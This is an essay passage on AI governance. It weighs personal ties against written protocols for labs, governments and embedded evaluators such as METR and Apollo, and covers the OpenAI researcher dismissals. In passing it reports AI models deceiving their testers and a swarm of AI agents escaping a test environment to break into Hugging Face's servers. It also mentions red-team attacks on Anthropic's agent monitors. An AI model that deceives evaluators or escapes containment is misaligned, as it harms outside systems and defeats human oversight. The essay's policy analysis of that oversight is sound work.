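The essay's examples are better evidence for the value of prepared proposals than for the value of relationships. The bank rescue law of 2008 grew out of a three-page Treasury draft written months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. But the Treasury's draft determined less of the outcome than the essay implies, since the House first voted the rescue down and Paulson later spent the money on bank shares instead of bad assets. The essay also acknowledges that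 all three of its examples, which include the PATRIOT Act, came from relationships inside government, so they provide little evidence about outsiders. And it doesn't count the crises after which a well-prepared proposal wasn't adopted.

### How much time there will be

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the shortage of time with a scenario in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy wrote after the real crisis that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

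In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version of the report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. If research goes twice as fast, a danger that would have arrived in two years arrives in one, but a regulator and an engineer still need just as long to get to know each other.

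AI could also save time by doing some of the negotiating, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building tools for making deals and advising leaders. Faster negotiation might make personal trust more important. Suppose an agreement takes ten days, eight for drafting and checking and two for the leaders to decide whether to believe each other. If an earlier friendship halves those two days, it saves a tenth of the total time. If AI cuts the drafting and checking to an hour, the same friendship saves about half. However, AI can imitate voices, so a leader who gets a call from an old colleague may need to hear a code word before acting on it.

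The crunch period may be longer than the ten-fold example suggests. *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* predicts that years will pass between the arrival of AI that does most human work and the arrival of AI that far exceeds people. In that case, many ties could form during the crunch period, as nearly half of the managers' close working ties did during the Swedish wildfire. Ties built in advance would matter mainly for emergencies that leave only days or weeks to respond.

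The same essay predicts that officials' phones will be "ringing with wake-up calls" about every kind of issue. An official who receives fifty urgent warnings may well start with those from people she knows. That would help well-connected experts be heard, whether or not their warnings are the most serious.

### Rival laboratories

If a laboratory discovers that its training method produces models that deceive their testers, its rivals probably need to know at once, because they may be using a similar one. But telling them could reveal how the method works. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* contrasts AI researchers with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. AI developers have enormous profits at stake and research findings to protect, which makes this kind of cooperation harder.

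Competition law is a further obstacle, and friendship may make it worse. American law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can infer such an agreement from informal conversations. Two chief executives who agreed by phone to delay their next models might face an investigation even if they had an excellent safety reason. A private call between friends also looks more like collusion than a minuted meeting with lawyers present. In 2015, Congress let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. A comparable exemption for AI safety might help rival laboratories cooperate more than further introductions would, since many of their staff have already worked together.

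Rivals can also agree without liking each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Only four months earlier, a judge had dismissed Musk's claims against Altman and OpenAI. They didn't agree out of friendship, but they may have been alarmed by a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems misbehaved. Publicly supporting a proposal commits a company to little, though, and companies would find it harder to agree on a step that would slow their own work, such as halting a training run.

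### Laboratories and governments

Governments already have plenty of contact with the AI industry. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* reports more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. Officials who can judge what the companies tell them may be scarcer, and Karnofsky urged governments to hire and train people who understand the most serious risks. Without that expertise, more introductions could simply give the industry more influence.

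*Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, relies on formal arrangements instead. It calls for secure channels for disclosing dangers and legal protection from retaliation for employees who report them. An engineer with that protection could warn an official she had never met. She might still hesitate if she didn't know how he would use the information, so the channel would be more useful if a few of the people receiving reports were known and trusted.

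However, people sometimes outlast institutions. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* notes that the US government narrowed the mission of its AI Safety Institute, and that advisory bodies have gone dormant or closed, one of them during an investigation. When a government abolishes an office, the former staff may be the only people who still know whom to contact.

### Who will still be in post

Suppose that a laboratory's head of security and a government official get to know each other well, and that each has an 80% chance of staying in post each year. The chance that both are still there after three years is

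$$0.8^3 \times 0.8^3 = 0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

So about three in four such ties would have lost at least one of their two officeholders. The 80% figure is invented, but it isn't obviously too low for fast-growing companies, where people also change jobs without leaving the company.

Introducing two people from each side at one meeting, rather than one from each, more than doubles the chance that a tie survives. The chance that at least one of the two remains is $1 - (1 - 0.8^3)^2 \approx 0.76$ for each organisation, so the chance that both organisations still have someone who knows the other side is about $0.76^2 \approx 0.58$.

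This assumes people leave independently of one another. A new president could replace both officials in the same week, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time in 2026.

A contact who changes jobs can still be useful. Researchers who move between laboratories become contacts at a rival, and the study of dormant ties found that trust often lasts through years without contact. But a former official can't authorise anything. The chance that both people in the example are still in post also depends on when they met, and would be 64% if they had met only one year before the crisis. Since nobody knows when the crunch period will begin, organisations would have to keep making new introductions.

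### How METR got inside Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic is the clearest example of an outside group gaining access to an AI company step by step. METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025. Later, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. IT之家 reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

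The terms of publication also changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto but can require the evaluators to remove certain kinds of information.

A year of working together probably made Anthropic more willing to let METR in. But the company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI firms promised to work with independent evaluators, and it needed to reassure investors before selling shares to the public. Either reason could have led it to admit evaluators it hardly knew.

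Access lets an evaluator read a company's files, but an employee who knows the evaluator may also mention a file the evaluator didn't know existed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists speaking directly to employees among the advantages of working inside a company. Evaluators who already know the systems and the staff should also be able to start work sooner in an emergency, though nobody seems to have measured how much sooner.

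OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. That may be long enough to make useful acquaintances, but those acquaintances will lapse if OpenAI doesn't renew the arrangement.

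Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a sensible guard against rumour, and OpenAI's directors might have benefited from a similar rule in 2023, when they relied on Sutskever's second-hand memo. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Evaluators can therefore still use an employee's remark to decide where to look.

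### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before signing these agreements, OpenAI had shown how risky such conversations could be for its employees. In July it revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

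ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He responded that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

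OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Familiarity with METR may have led three experienced people to say more than they should have, or OpenAI may have punished them for using the relationships their work required. In either case, a written list of what staff could tell METR, and who could approve exceptions, would have made the dispute less likely.

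The firings' effect on other employees may matter more than the loss of three contacts. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They were defending themselves, and nobody has published a measure of how much OpenAI's staff now tell outsiders. But the fear is plausible, because employees who don't know exactly what they may say have good reason to say less than they're allowed to. OpenAI's agreement with METR six weeks later gives evaluators more formal access, but it can't make employees volunteer information.

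### Evaluators with friends at the company

The close relationships that help evaluators learn things may also make them reluctant to publish what they learn. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such connections, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

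Anthropic's own test of independence is mainly financial. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but these criteria don't cover friendship. METR meets them well, since Anthropic doesn't pay it and it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Accenture is a harder case, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, whose assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

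METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is evidence that METR's staff don't simply protect their friends, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they found something that could halt a product worth billions.

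The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A law could give AI evaluators similar protection without requiring them to know anyone. Auditing also offers a remedy for excessive closeness. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. Rotation would break ties the evaluators had built, so a company would have to stagger it to avoid losing all those ties just before a crisis.

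In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would rather reduce the need for trusted insiders. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for others to check. Publishing more evidence would help people who have no friends at a laboratory. Some of that evidence could also help criminals or competitors, which is Anthropic's reason for showing it to evaluators instead.

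### Written protocols and joint exercises

A written protocol lets strangers do much of what friends would otherwise arrange informally. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims in advance and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Any competent team with the right data could test that claim, so the work could continue if all six of Apollo's people left. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if they don't affect decisions. A protocol could help by specifying who must stop a training run, and on what evidence, before anyone has a commercial reason to dispute it.

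Protocols work less well for dangers their authors didn't foresee. As Cotra notes, no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so no checklist can be complete. When the evidence is ambiguous, an official has to decide how seriously to take an engineer's worry, and it helps to know whether that engineer worries easily.

Joint exercises offer some of both benefits because they introduce people while they practise the procedures, much as the airline crews in NASA's simulator had got to know one another by flying together. They may also harm a group's judgment less than social events do, as Mullen's review of groupthink experiments suggests. But they take staff away from other work, and the hurricane exercise before Katrina did limited good because governments only partly acted on its lessons.

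An exercise can also show how much an organisation depends on particular people. A laboratory, a rival laboratory, a government office and METR could rehearse their response to the same escape of AI agents twice, the second time with everyone's usual contacts on leave. If the second response took much longer, the organisations would need to introduce more of their people to one another or write better instructions for those who fill in for the usual contacts.
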